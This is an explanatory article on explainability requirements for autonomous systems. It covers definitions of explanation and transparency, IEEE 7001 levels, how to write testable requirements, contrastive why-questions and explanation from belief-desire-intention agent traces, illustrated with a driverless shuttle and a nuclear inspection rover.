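# Explainability requirements for autonomous systems: explaining the rationale, location and ethical basis of their actions

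## What it means for an autonomous system to explain an action

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A driverless vehicle picks its path through traffic. An inspection robot in a nuclear waste store works out which way to go when its route is blocked. A software agent may cancel an order or change a database on its owner's behalf. People set the task in advance and the system decides the individual steps, so questions about why it took a step, where it did so and what justified it tend to come afterwards. Explainability requirements are the provisions in laws, technical standards and engineering specifications that require the system, or the people who build and run it, to answer these questions.

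Attempts to build systems that explain their actions predate the current generation of AI. Some early expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by human specialists, simply replayed their chain of reasoning. By 1994, according to Langley, Meadows and colleagues in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017), W. L. Johnson had developed agents for tactical air combat that recorded their decisions during a mission, gave reasons on request and answered questions about what would have happened otherwise. Langley and colleagues called the general ability "explainable agency" and identified the setting that makes it hard, in which an agent receives instructions, works for a long time with little or no human contact, and explains its actions only at the end.

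Standards bodies define autonomy differently. The 2021 transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers vehicles, care robots, chatbots and diagnostic programs. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the draft's definition, under which a system is autonomous if it can make decisions itself in response to some input. This includes a program that recommends loans, even if a bank officer can reject the recommendation. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, is much stricter. It reserves "autonomous" for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Under that definition, a shuttle bus that cannot leave its route is merely automated.

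For explanation, it is useful to call a system autonomous when it acts without a person approving the action, because the missing approval creates the need for an account. A bank officer who really does decide on a loan can be asked for the reasons. When a shuttle crosses a road marking on its own, there is no such person to ask, whether or not the shuttle can also rewrite its goals.

### A shuttle, a van and a cyclist

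Suppose a driverless shuttle on a two-way street comes up behind a van parked in its lane. It crosses the solid centre line to pass the van, then brakes hard for an oncoming cyclist, who falls. Nobody on board or in a control room approved the crossing or the braking.

An explanation here needs to cover two things the shuttle did, crossing and braking, and one it refrained from doing, waiting behind the van. The cyclist's fall is not one of the shuttle's actions. She may have fallen because the shuttle was in the way, because the braking startled her, or because she hit a pothole, and a complete account of the shuttle's conduct might not establish which.

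### The parts of an explanation

In their 2026 paper *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger compared four earlier definitions and separated the parts of an explanation. The *explanandum* is what needs explaining. The *explainer* gives information about it to the *explainee*. The *context* includes the surroundings, the people involved and the time. The *goal* is what the explanation is meant to achieve. They define an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of the explanandum, in a context and with a goal. They chose "contributes to" because one message seldom explains everything, and people usually go back and forth until they understand enough. Rival formal definitions exist, but for most purposes an explanation can be defined as information that helps a particular person understand a particular action in a particular context.

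The explainer need not be the system that acted. Leue and colleagues give the example of a networked coffee machine. Bob orders a coffee, gets nothing, and later learns from an app on his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself. The app explains the machine's failure at a different time and in a different setting. When a system explains its own actions, Leue and colleagues call this *self-explainability*. The shuttle might announce its own reasons through a loudspeaker, but the cyclist is more likely to get an explanation weeks later in a letter from the operating company.

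The cyclist is also only one of many possible explainees. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance on driverless vehicles, lists passengers, pedestrians, other road users, developers, repair technicians, regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. A passenger may want to know whether to stay on board, while an investigator wants to find out what went wrong. A file of steering angles could be the best explanation available to the shuttle's engineers but would explain nothing to the cyclist. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) adds that in an emergency a system may do better to give less detail, since a long answer uses up time that people need to avert the danger.

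### Explainability and its neighbours

Explainability is the capacity to supply explanations of this kind. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines it relative to an audience, as the property of an AI system that lets a particular group of people understand why it behaves as it does. A shuttle is explainable to its passengers if a passenger who asks why it left its lane gets an answer she can follow about the van and the next stop. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, reporting on a research workshop in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), concede that universally accepted definitions of explainability, transparency and interpretability "are yet to be found". The terms are still worth distinguishing, because a system can have one of these properties and lack another.

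*Transparency* is broader than explainability. The IEEE draft that Winfield and colleagues describe defines it as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, from the system or its designers, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. If the shuttle's manufacturer gives a safety regulator the source code, test results and details of the training data, the shuttle becomes much more transparent to the regulator, but its passengers understand it no better than before.

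*Interpretability* is a property of the model, the part of the software that turns inputs into decisions. In the final draft of its 2025 specification, ISO/IEC calls a model intrinsically interpretable if people can understand its decision process from its structure or content. Access to a model does not make it interpretable, because a person can open a file of several million numerical parameters and learn nothing from it. A shuttle with an interpretable model might follow a short table of rules, one of which allows it to pass a stationary vehicle only if the opposite lane is clear for sixty metres. An engineer could then work out by hand what the shuttle would do. Usage varies widely. In a draft taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) tied interpretability to whether people can use a model's output to make a meaningful decision, and explainability to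 whether they can easily understand how the model operates. This definition of explainability is close to what ISO/IEC means by intrinsic interpretability.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes *traceability* as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. For the shuttle, that would mean having records of which software release and map it was running, who had last changed the minimum passing distance, and who had approved the change. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an older engineering definition from an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, which concerns relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. Neither definition requires a reason for the action, so the shuttle can meet both without anyone having told the cyclist why it was on her side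 of the road.

*Justification* is a claim that the action was right, not an account of what caused it. Suppose the local traffic code lets vehicles cross a solid line to get round an obstruction when the way is clear. The operator can cite that rule to defend the shuttle's crossing even if the rule appears nowhere in the software and the shuttle crossed because a neural network gave that path the highest score. In ISO/IEC's draft, a rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives information sufficient to choose that decision, without assuming anything about what affected it. The draft counts an intelligible expression of either as an explanation. This broad definition lets an operator explain the crossing without mentioning what produced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the action, regardless of whether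 anyone can follow it.

### Two meanings of "post hoc"

The Latin phrase means "after this", and writers on explainability do not agree on what "this" is.

Some papers classify explanations by whether they come before or after the event they explain. Leue and colleagues write *t*<sub>E</sub> for the time of an explanation and *t*<sub>X</sub> for the time of the thing it explains. The explanation is post hoc if *t*<sub>E</sub> > *t*<sub>X</sub>, ante hoc if *t*<sub>E</sub> < *t*<sub>X</sub>, and otherwise simultaneous. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) also uses "post hoc" to mean after the event, and points out that people can get such explanations only if they still have access to the robot, which most people who come across a robot in public do not.

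Others use "post hoc" to mean after training. ISO/IEC's draft defines a post hoc explanation as one built by analysing a model after its training or development. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the explanation as the output of a separate procedure, not of the model. Heat maps are the familiar example in driving. The procedure works backwards through an image-recognition network, from its output to the camera picture, and marks the regions that most influenced the result.

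The two senses of "post hoc" are easy to confuse. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) uses both in the same passage, describing post hoc methods as techniques that take a trained model as given and as explaining decisions "only after the fact". Often both descriptions are true, but either can be true without the other.

The rover that Luckcuck and colleagues use as a worked example shows an explanation after the event with no outside method. It patrols a nuclear waste store, taking radiation readings at a series of waypoints. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B its sensors register an obstacle. The decision-making software turns the reading into a stored statement, a "belief" in the jargon, that something blocks the way. Because the rover must not collide with obstacles, the software drops the plan for B and heads to Waypoint C. The operator later asks why it went to C instead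 of B. A component called the Explainer retrieves the reading, the belief and the change of plan, and builds the answer from them. Nobody has to probe a finished model from outside, because these are the very items the software used in choosing. (The architecture is a design and not yet a working robot, but nothing in the steps is exotic.)

Conversely, a method can be post hoc in ISO/IEC's sense before there is any event to explain. Engineers can fit a simple, readable model, called a surrogate, to the behaviour of a complicated one, and use it to describe how the shuttle's planner treats parked vehicles in general. They can do this in a laboratory months before the first passenger boards.

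Some explanations are post hoc in neither sense. An inspector might ask the rover why it *can't* go to Waypoint X. The Explainer then has the decision-making software evaluate the instruction without moving, a "dry run", and reports that X lies closer to a storage drum than the rules allow. The shuttle could produce all four combinations:

| | Once the action is over | Before or during the action |
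|---|---|---|
| **Method applied from outside to a trained model** | An investigator computes a heat map from the recorded camera images a week after the fall | Engineers build a surrogate of the planner before the service opens |
| **Account drawn from the system's own decision-making** | The operator retrieves the planner's stored reasons for crossing the line | A screen on board displays the planner's reason as the shuttle pulls out |

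Two separate terms avoid confusing when an explanation is given with how it is produced. An *after-the-fact explanation* is given once the action is over, by whatever means. A *post hoc method* explains a trained model from outside, whenever it is used.

### Why, where and by what right

People will put three questions to the shuttle's operator, and they call for different kinds of answer.

The shuttle's rationale is the set of goals, beliefs and alternatives that led it to cross the line instead of waiting. It had a stop to reach, and its software classed the van as parked and the opposite lane as clear, and rated waiting as the worse option. Langley and colleagues similarly require an agent to state the alternatives it considered, its reasons for choosing among them and what it expected from each.

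The question *Where did it act?* covers both a place on the road and a place in the software. The place on the road is how far over the line the shuttle was, at what moment, and how far from the cyclist. In the software, the fault could have started in any of the main driving operations, which Omeiza and Kunze divide into perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception may have missed the cyclist behind the van. Localisation, which estimates the vehicle's own position, may have been half a metre out. The planner may have misjudged how long the pass would take, or the control software may have applied the brakes late. The shuttle's logged position on the road comes from localisation, so a fault there could make that record wrong too. Nico Hochgeschwender argues in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) that explanations of autonomous systems have to cover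 the full software stack. For a software agent, which has no road, "where" mostly means which step or component. Even then a plain log is not enough, because according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), "which component caused this" has an answer only if the record lets someone re-run a named step with a different action while holding the rest of the run fixed.

The ethical basis of an action is the rule, value or principle that made it permissible or preferable. A solid line ordinarily forbids crossing, so an explanation of why the vehicle crossed it has to name the exception or the competing value. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) identifies plans that violate norms as the case where explaining the principles behind them matters most. Braking hard for the cyclist also needs an ethical justification, though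 less obviously, because it can throw a standing passenger to the floor.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. "The planner judged the opposite lane to be clear" partly explains why the shuttle pulled out, but it doesn't establish whether the planner or the cameras got the lane wrong, or whether a driverless vehicle should cross a solid line based on that judgement.

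## Turning "explainable" into a testable requirement

In engineering, a requirement states something a system must do, or a quality it must have, in terms that let someone later check whether the finished system meets it. "The shuttle shall stop within twelve metres from 25 km/h on a wet road" is a requirement because an engineer can measure the stopping distance. If the wording were "The shuttle shall be explainable", engineers could not settle whether a given shuttle passes, because it does not specify what the shuttle must explain, to whom, how soon, or what would count as failing.

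Engineers usually class explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning an attribute of a system or a constraint on it, like security or usability. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) warn in *Exploring Explainability* that such requirements are hard to elicit, negotiate and validate. Explainability has the added difficulty that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand it, as Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. Research has not cleared this up. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) covers 105 studies, and only 56 of them define explainability, explicitly or implicitly.

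### Definitions with blanks to fill in

Several research groups have responded by treating "explainable" as a relation. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives an early version, in which a system *S* is explainable by means *M*, with respect to an explanandum *X* and a target group *G*, if *M* can produce an explanation of *X* for *G*. Something counts as an explanation only if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand *X*.

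Their example is a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but the average driver could not, so the log does not explain the detour to drivers. An accident symbol on the map might. The word "representative" means that the symbol can still qualify as an explanation even if an occasional driver cannot read maps.

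Later definitions keep this structure. Köhl and colleagues added the context *C*, which matters because people may be able to understand a complicated matter in an hour but not in ten seconds. Chazette and colleagues built their definition from 229 papers and a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues added increasing levels of explainability to theirs in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (2023). The unified definition that Leue and colleagues published in 2026 also includes a goal, θ, taken from *Explainability Engineering Challenges* by Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff (2024).

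| | What needs explaining | To whom | By what | Other variables | Required effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Explanandum *X*, with respect to an aspect *Y* | Any representative *R* of target group *G* | Means *M*, producing explanation *E* | Context *C* | Makes *R* understand *X* |
| Chazette and colleagues | Aspect *X* of system *S* | Addressee *A* | Entity *E*, giving information *I* | Context *C* | Enables *A* to understand *X* |
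| Bersani and colleagues | Explanandum *X* | Target group *G* | Means *M*, producing explanation *E* | Context *C* | Makes *X* interpretable by *G* |
| Leue and colleagues | Explanandum *X* of system *S*<sub>X</sub>, in context *C*<sub>X</sub> | Any representative *R* of target group *G* | Means *M* of system *S*<sub>E</sub>, in context *C*<sub>E</sub>, producing explanation *E* | Goal θ | Contributes to *R*'s understanding of *X* |

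(The letter *E* is a trap for anyone reading these papers side by side. It stands for the explainer in Chazette and colleagues' definition and for the explanation in the other three.)

The choice of definition affects what a shuttle has to do to pass. Bohlender and Köhl accept manuals and human experts as means of explanation, so a shuttle could be explainable under their definition if its manufacturer employs an engineer who answers questions by phone. A city that wants the vehicle itself to provide the explanations must require self-explainability, which in the 2026 notation is the special case *S*<sub>E</sub> = *S*<sub>X</sub>.

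The required effect matters even more. A message that leaves the representative passenger with only partial understanding is not an explanation under Köhl and colleagues' definition, but it is under Leue and colleagues' 2026 definition, which requires only a contribution to understanding. That standard is very low, since even "Route adjusted" tells a passenger something. Anyone who puts the 2026 definition into a contract will have to specify how much understanding is enough.

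### The requirements Leue and colleagues distil

Leue and colleagues list nine specific requirements under a general requirement that the system be explainable (R0). The explaining system must be able to produce explanations (R1, producibility), and these must contribute to the target group's understanding (R2, understandability). To be understandable, explanations need a form people can take in (R3, presentation) and content they can interpret (R4, content). They must also follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings (R5, correctness). R6, goodness, combines correctness with a measurable gain in understanding.

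The last three are recommendations, worded with "should" instead of "must". The system should be able to vary when it explains (R7, timing) and whether it explains a single decision or its general behaviour (R8, scope). Engineers should be able to model the explainee, the context, the system and the explanation itself (R9, modelability), because the explainer derives its answers from these models.

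None of the ten dimensions contains a number or a test procedure. Leue and colleagues present them as high-level and not as a complete set, and checked them against only two invented traffic scenarios. In the first, a traffic management system warns a passenger about roadworks before she notices the delay. In the second, an emergency driver asks how to get through a congested junction and receives a route, plus live images so that he can check it. The second scenario in particular persuaded them that the definition of an explanation should include correctness, so they propose a stricter one, under which information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably aids understanding. Schwammberger (2024) had already argued for both conditions, proposing that systems engineers derive correct explanations from specifications and that social scientists work out how to fit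 them to people.

"Provably correct" is a demanding requirement for a shuttle's explanations. Engineers may be able to prove that the planner follows its passing rule, but no proof about the software can establish that a van is parked, since the driver may be about to pull away. Leue and colleagues concede that models of the surroundings are always idealised and so cannot be completely correct. One solution is to word the explanation as a report of what the software concluded. An engineer can check the statement "The shuttle classed the van as parked" against the log, and it can be true even if the van was waiting to turn.

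### IEEE 7001-2021 and its levels

The IEEE standard on transparency starts instead from features that an assessor can look for. IEEE approved it on 8 December 2021 and published it in March 2022. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. It distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the wider public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At each level, the assessor decides only whether the specified property is demonstrably present.

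Winfield and colleagues, several of whom helped to write the standard, published an abbreviated version of the draft levels for robots. These are the scales for users and accident investigators:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in various circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
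| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and commands to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also contains high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also contains the reasons for those decisions |
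| 5 | No definition | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative from level 2 to level 5. The users' levels are independent of one another, so a manufacturer can offer a "why" function without an interactive manual. For the shuttle's crossing, a level 2 log would contain the camera images and steering commands, but the investigator would have to guess the reason for them. The log includes part of the shuttle's rationale only from level 4. Level 4 also requires access to the inside of the control software, which a robot's ordinary programming interface does not normally give. The working group deliberately set some levels beyond the state of the art in robotics at the time it drafted the standard, namely user levels 3 and 4.

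However, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for even one group, so a shuttle with only a user manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want manufacturers to report the level for each group. To decide which levels a product needs, they recommend an ethical risk assessment, a systematic search for possible harms, including deception and loss of privacy as well as injury.

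One worked example is RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an online chatbot for conversation and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment identified hazards such as people tripping over the bear and a child believing that it cares for her. It also found that nobody could properly investigate an accident, because the bear kept no log. The transparency assessment assumes that the designers have since added a data recorder.

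RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual that covers the risks, including hacking, and the whole family gets an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public, because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Certifiers can see a toy-safety certificate and a description of how the manufacturer validated the bear, investigators have the log, and lawyers can consult the risk assessment.

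This is a respectable result for a robot that cannot explain any of its actions. RoboTED has no "why" function, and its log contains no reasons. If it crawled to the top of the stairs and a parent tripped over it, investigators could learn its general habits from the manual and which motors ran from the log, but not why it went there. The standard covers transparency in general, though, and the assessment makes the gap easy to spot, because RoboTED gives investigators level 2 when they would need level 4.

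In their other example, Winfield and colleagues use the scales to specify a hospital vacuum cleaner before it is designed. The fictional manufacturer has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides against logging reasons because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn, a justification that a shuttle operator could hardly use.

### Finding out what people need explained

The levels do not determine which questions a passenger or an inspector will have. Engineers identify these through *elicitation*, usually with interviews, surveys, focus groups, observation and prototypes. Simply asking people whether they want explanations works badly. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) point to two distortions: hypothetical bias, which arises when people answer about a situation they are only imagining, and the "why-not mentality", in which people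 tend to say yes to an explanation because its drawbacks do not occur to them. A shuttle designed around such answers might give too many explanations. Researchers have tried to detect the need for an explanation from biometric signals instead, so far without reliable results.

Scenarios are a better prompt because asking what someone wants to know at a particular moment produces content that an engineer can put in a requirement. Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022), in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, interviewed people about explanations in the nuclear industry. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with the way people explain things. Sixteen interviews are enough to reveal kinds of information that designers had overlooked,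 but too few to show how common each need is. The scenarios are also imagined, so the answers are still subject to hypothetical bias.

Luckcuck and colleagues recommend sampling every group that will depend on the explanations. For a nuclear robot, these groups include the regulator as well as the operators. For ethical requirements, they suggest using vignettes, short stories that raise the issue indirectly, because people asked directly about ethics tend to give the answer that makes them look good.

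Obaidi and colleagues summarise an industrial case study in which interviews produced the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent, while surveys collected the most needs overall, with more repetition. Participants named more needs, and a wider variety of them, when the researchers introduced a ready-made taxonomy after letting them speak freely. The order probably matters, because people who see the taxonomy first may confine themselves to it.

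### Rewriting the shuttle's requirement

Obaidi and colleagues also looked at how to write the requirement once the need is known. They drew on earlier literature, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners, and settled on ten properties, each with a writing instruction. Several of the instructions are useful here. Writers should use measurable terms, avoid words like "fast" and "appropriate", limit each requirement to one aspect, and name the actor, the trigger, the behaviour and the expected outcome.

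Following the guideline does not guarantee a good result. Six practitioners wrote requirements by hand and with a tool based on a language model. The tool cut the average time from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, but 18 developers who rated the results found no significant difference in quality. One of the worst requirements written with the tool required a mathematics app to explain its interface through features such as tooltips and clear error messages. It did not specify which parts of the interface confused people, when the explanations should appear, or how anyone would verify them. The study dealt with everyday apps, but "the shuttle shall explain its manoeuvres" has the same faults. "Manoeuvres" might include every small steering correction, and a line in an engineer's log might count as explaining them.

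A testable version has to start with one manoeuvre and one audience. For passengers and the crossing of the centre line, it could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Audience | Passengers with no training on the shuttle, including those who cannot see or cannot hear |
| Trigger | A front wheel touches a solid centre line |
| Content | What the software classed as the obstruction, and why the planner chose passing over waiting |
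| Time limit | The message starts within two seconds of the trigger and lasts no more than six |
| Pass criterion for delivery | The message appears on the screen and plays over the loudspeaker within the limit in at least 198 of 200 crossings on a test track |
| Pass criterion for truth | In all 200 crossings, the obstruction and the reason in the message match the planner's stored entries |
| Pass criterion for understanding | After experiencing one crossing, at least 45 of 50 first-time passengers pick the right reason from five options and correctly predict whether the shuttle would have crossed with a car approaching |

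An explanation such as "The van ahead appears parked, so waiting won't help. The other lane appears clear" would satisfy the content line. The requirement includes both a screen and a loudspeaker because, as Bohlender and Köhl point out, a purely acoustic message explains nothing to a deaf person. The numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would have to justify them through elicitation and a risk assessment.

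Hard braking needs its own requirement because a passenger grabbing for a handrail cannot take in a message until the shuttle has stopped. Explanations for accident investigators also need a separate requirement, with different content and a different deadline. The operator might have three days to hand over a time-stamped record of the options the planner considered, how it rated each, and which software release it was running. To test this, an investigator who has never met the engineers could receive the records of twenty staged crossings, and the system would pass if the investigator could work out the reason for the shuttle's actions in each one.

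Software can check some of this continuously. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on a robotic arm for catching space debris, in which engineers wrote 20 requirements and formalised them in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning for time. Run-time monitors, programs that check a system as it operates, then detected faults that the researchers had deliberately injected. A similar monitor could flag every late message on the shuttle. The project also found that requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware, which is a good reason to test the shuttle's loudspeaker in a full, noisy cabin.

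### Delivered, understood or true?

Presence tests like those in IEEE 7001 check whether an explanation was given, but not whether it was true or whether anyone understood it. An assessor who checks only that a robot has a "why" function would pass one that gave the same stock answer every time, even though that answer would violate the draft standard's own definition of transparency. According to Winfield and colleagues, members of the working group also argued about whether an explanation was preferable to a plain log. Some doubted that it was, because an explanation adds the system's own interpretation, which could be wrong.

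Good wording will not solve the problem either, because a well-written requirement can still specify an explanation that no passenger wants. The practitioners whom Obaidi and colleagues surveyed ranked correctness among the most important properties of a requirement, yet it is missing from the final ten. Correctness here means that the requirement matches what the stakeholder needs, which nobody can judge from the text alone.

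Testers can measure understanding if they take some care. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish understanding something from merely feeling that one does, and they suggest looking at effects, such as whether an engineer can fix a bug after reading an explanation of it. They caution that an engineer who is simply given the fix can repair the bug without understanding it. Similarly, shuttle passengers could pick "parked van" from a list because they had just read those words on the screen. The criterion above therefore also includes the question about an approaching car, which the message does not answer directly.

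*How much informative is your XAI?* (2023) proposes a more demanding test of the same sort. People who know nothing about nuclear power operate a simulated reactor alongside an expert robot, and have a fixed time to discover the goal of the task and the rules behind the robot's actions. The test measures how informative the robot's explanations are by what participants discover, rather than by asking their opinion of the explanations. Such a test needs participants, a simulator and time, which may explain why checking for a feature is much more common.

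It is harder to test whether an explanation is true. Comparing the shuttle's message with the planner's entries would reveal whether the message generator invents reasons, but it would not prove that those entries determined the steering. On a test track, engineers know whether the van is parked, and they can change one thing at a time, for example by sending a car down the opposite lane, to see whether the manoeuvre and the message change together. They cannot change the conditions this way on a public street after an accident.

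The objection therefore defeats a requirement that covers only whether an explanation is delivered. If the requirement also has criteria for whether people understand the explanation and whether it is true, the remaining dispute is over how good the tests are and where to set the pass marks. A pass mark of 45 out of 50 would allow a message that one passenger in ten misunderstands, and the operator should have to justify that figure as it would a braking distance.

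## Rationale: why it did this and not something else

How the shuttle generates a message such as "The van ahead appears parked, so waiting won't help" depends on how its software makes decisions. Some systems choose actions by reasoning over explicit goals and beliefs, and engineers can have them store each step. Others use one large neural network to turn camera images into a path. Such a network doesn't produce a list of reasons by default, so engineers have to train it to generate one alongside the path.

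### Causes, reasons and goals

The rover in the nuclear waste store gave up on Waypoint B and drove to Waypoint C. Its *goal* was to take a radiation reading at every waypoint. Its *reason* for turning away from B was its belief that something blocked the way, which counted against B because of the rule against collisions. A *cause* is anything that helped produce the turn. The goal and the belief were causes, since the software used both, but so were the battery's charge and the safety margin a programmer had set two years earlier.

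Some behaviour has a cause but no reason. If a worn bearing makes the rover drift left, the right answer to "why did you drift left?" is the worn bearing, and an explanation in terms of goals would be false.

A full list of causes would never end, and people who ask why want only a few of them. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all, which is probably what the questioner wanted to know.

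A question of the form "why this and not that?" is a *contrastive question*. What happened is the *fact*, and the alternative is the *foil*. The foil determines which causes belong in the answer. If the operator asks why the rover went to C and not B, the answer is the obstacle. If she asks why it went to C and not D, the answer might be that C was closer. If she asks why it didn't stay where it was, the answer is its goal of taking the readings.

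Krarup and colleagues tested how common contrastive questions are by showing 15 people plans from three domains. They collected 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions, and classed 151 of the 168 (89.9%) as contrastive. However, the largest group, with 75 questions, has the form "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?" The foil there is only the absence of the action, and a researcher could supply that foil for almost any why-question.

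A larger collection gives a very different picture. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, had 100 people watch or read about household robots and write down questions for the robots. The instructions called for questions that would make the robot explain itself, yet only 9.8% of the 1,893 questions were why-questions, and only 28% of those stated a contrast. Participants most often asked about details of what the robot had done (21.4%). On average, they rated why-questions second-lowest in importance among the 12 categories, well below questions about how the robot would handle potential problems.

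So most why-questions are contrastive if we count implied foils, but most questions to robots are not why-questions. The two groups of participants were also in different situations. Krarup and colleagues' participants knew the planning model well and were examining a finished plan, more like an inspector at a waste store than someone watching a robot fold laundry.

### What an explainable agent has to be able to do

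Langley and colleagues' idea of explainable agency covers more than why-questions, beginning with the alternatives the agent weighed while planning. The rover would have to report that it had also considered a longer route to B and how long it expected that route to take.

The agent must also report what it did, at a level of detail that suits the listener. "I inspected the north aisle" may be enough for a shift supervisor, while a technician might need the order of the waypoints and an engineer the wheel commands. Langley and colleagues want the agent to connect these actions to the inferences, goals and plans behind them. Many of Wachowiak and colleagues' participants asked simply what the robot had done, so this may be the ability people use most.

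When events depart from the plan, the agent must explain what changed and how it adapted. On request, it should suggest what would have been better in hindsight and describe what it would have done in other circumstances. It must express all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise, even if it stores them in some other form.

Detecting a departure requires a record of what the agent expected. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), whose planner outputs expected states along with each plan. A controller compares these with incoming observations. When they differ, it looks for an explanation, such as a hidden object, and may then set a new goal. ARTUE needs this explanation for its own planning, but an operator would also want to hear about the mismatch.

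Langley and colleagues conclude that an explainable agent needs an *episodic memory*, a record of the states, actions and values it considered, how execution went, and any anomalies that made it revise the plan. They compare this with the "think-aloud" transcripts that psychologists collect from people solving problems. Recording rejected options is the demanding part, because a log of wheel commands would not contain the route that the rover decided against. In 2017 they knew of no system with all four abilities, although they thought that most of the necessary technology already existed.

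### Walking back through the rover's trace

The rover's design uses a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the information it has stored about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Engineers write plans in advance. The agent picks one that suits its beliefs and follows it until new information triggers another.

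Luckcuck and colleagues place the agent and the Explainer together in a "Central Executive" and route all the system's information through it. Other components may exchange data directly, to avoid bottlenecks, as long as the Central Executive receives the same data at the same time. Otherwise the rover could act on information that the Explainer did not receive.

The stored trace for the turn towards C might look like this. The entries are invented, but they follow the design:

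| Entry | Kind | What the software stored | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor reading | Solid object 1.8 m ahead | – |
| 2 | Belief | An obstacle blocks the way from A to B | 1 |
| 3 | Plan dropped | "Drive to B", because its path must be clear | 2 |
| 4 | Plan chosen | "Drive to C", because C still needs a reading and the path there is clear | 3 |
| 5 | Action | Turn towards C | 4 |

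To explain the turn, the Explainer starts at entry 5 and works backwards. The action belongs to the plan in entry 4, which the agent adopted because it had dropped the plan in entry 3. It had dropped that plan because of the belief in entry 2, which came from the sensor reading in entry 1. The Explainer can then report that the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching a picture of the supposed obstacle so the operator can check it.

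The operator rarely needs the whole chain of reasons. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of a behaviour. For some behaviours, though, mentioning the condition that made them possible helped. The larger study's researchers suspected that its goal-based explanations may have done well partly because they were longer and more detailed.

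Related methods already run on real robots. In *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022) gave the humanoid robot Pepper "needs", such as social contact and energy, which trigger its intentions. If Pepper approaches someone who has just entered the room, that person can ask why, and then ask for more detail. The robot builds its answers by tracing the internal decisions that led to the behaviour. Stange and colleagues checked that the prototype worked in a laboratory, but this does not show that it would work in a nuclear store.

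Language models have made it easy to turn log entries into sentences, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without the relevant logs might make up its answers. The rover's operator could then receive a fluent explanation involving an obstacle that appears nowhere in the trace.

### Using the foil to shorten the answer

Even a small agent can have many reasons for one action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) arranges the agent's goals and actions in a tree and finds three kinds of explanatory factor in it: desires, beliefs and *valuings*. A desire is a goal higher up the branch that leads to the action. Beliefs cover the conditions that made the action possible and those that ruled out other options. A valuing is a preference for one available option over another, and it explains why the agent did not choose the other.

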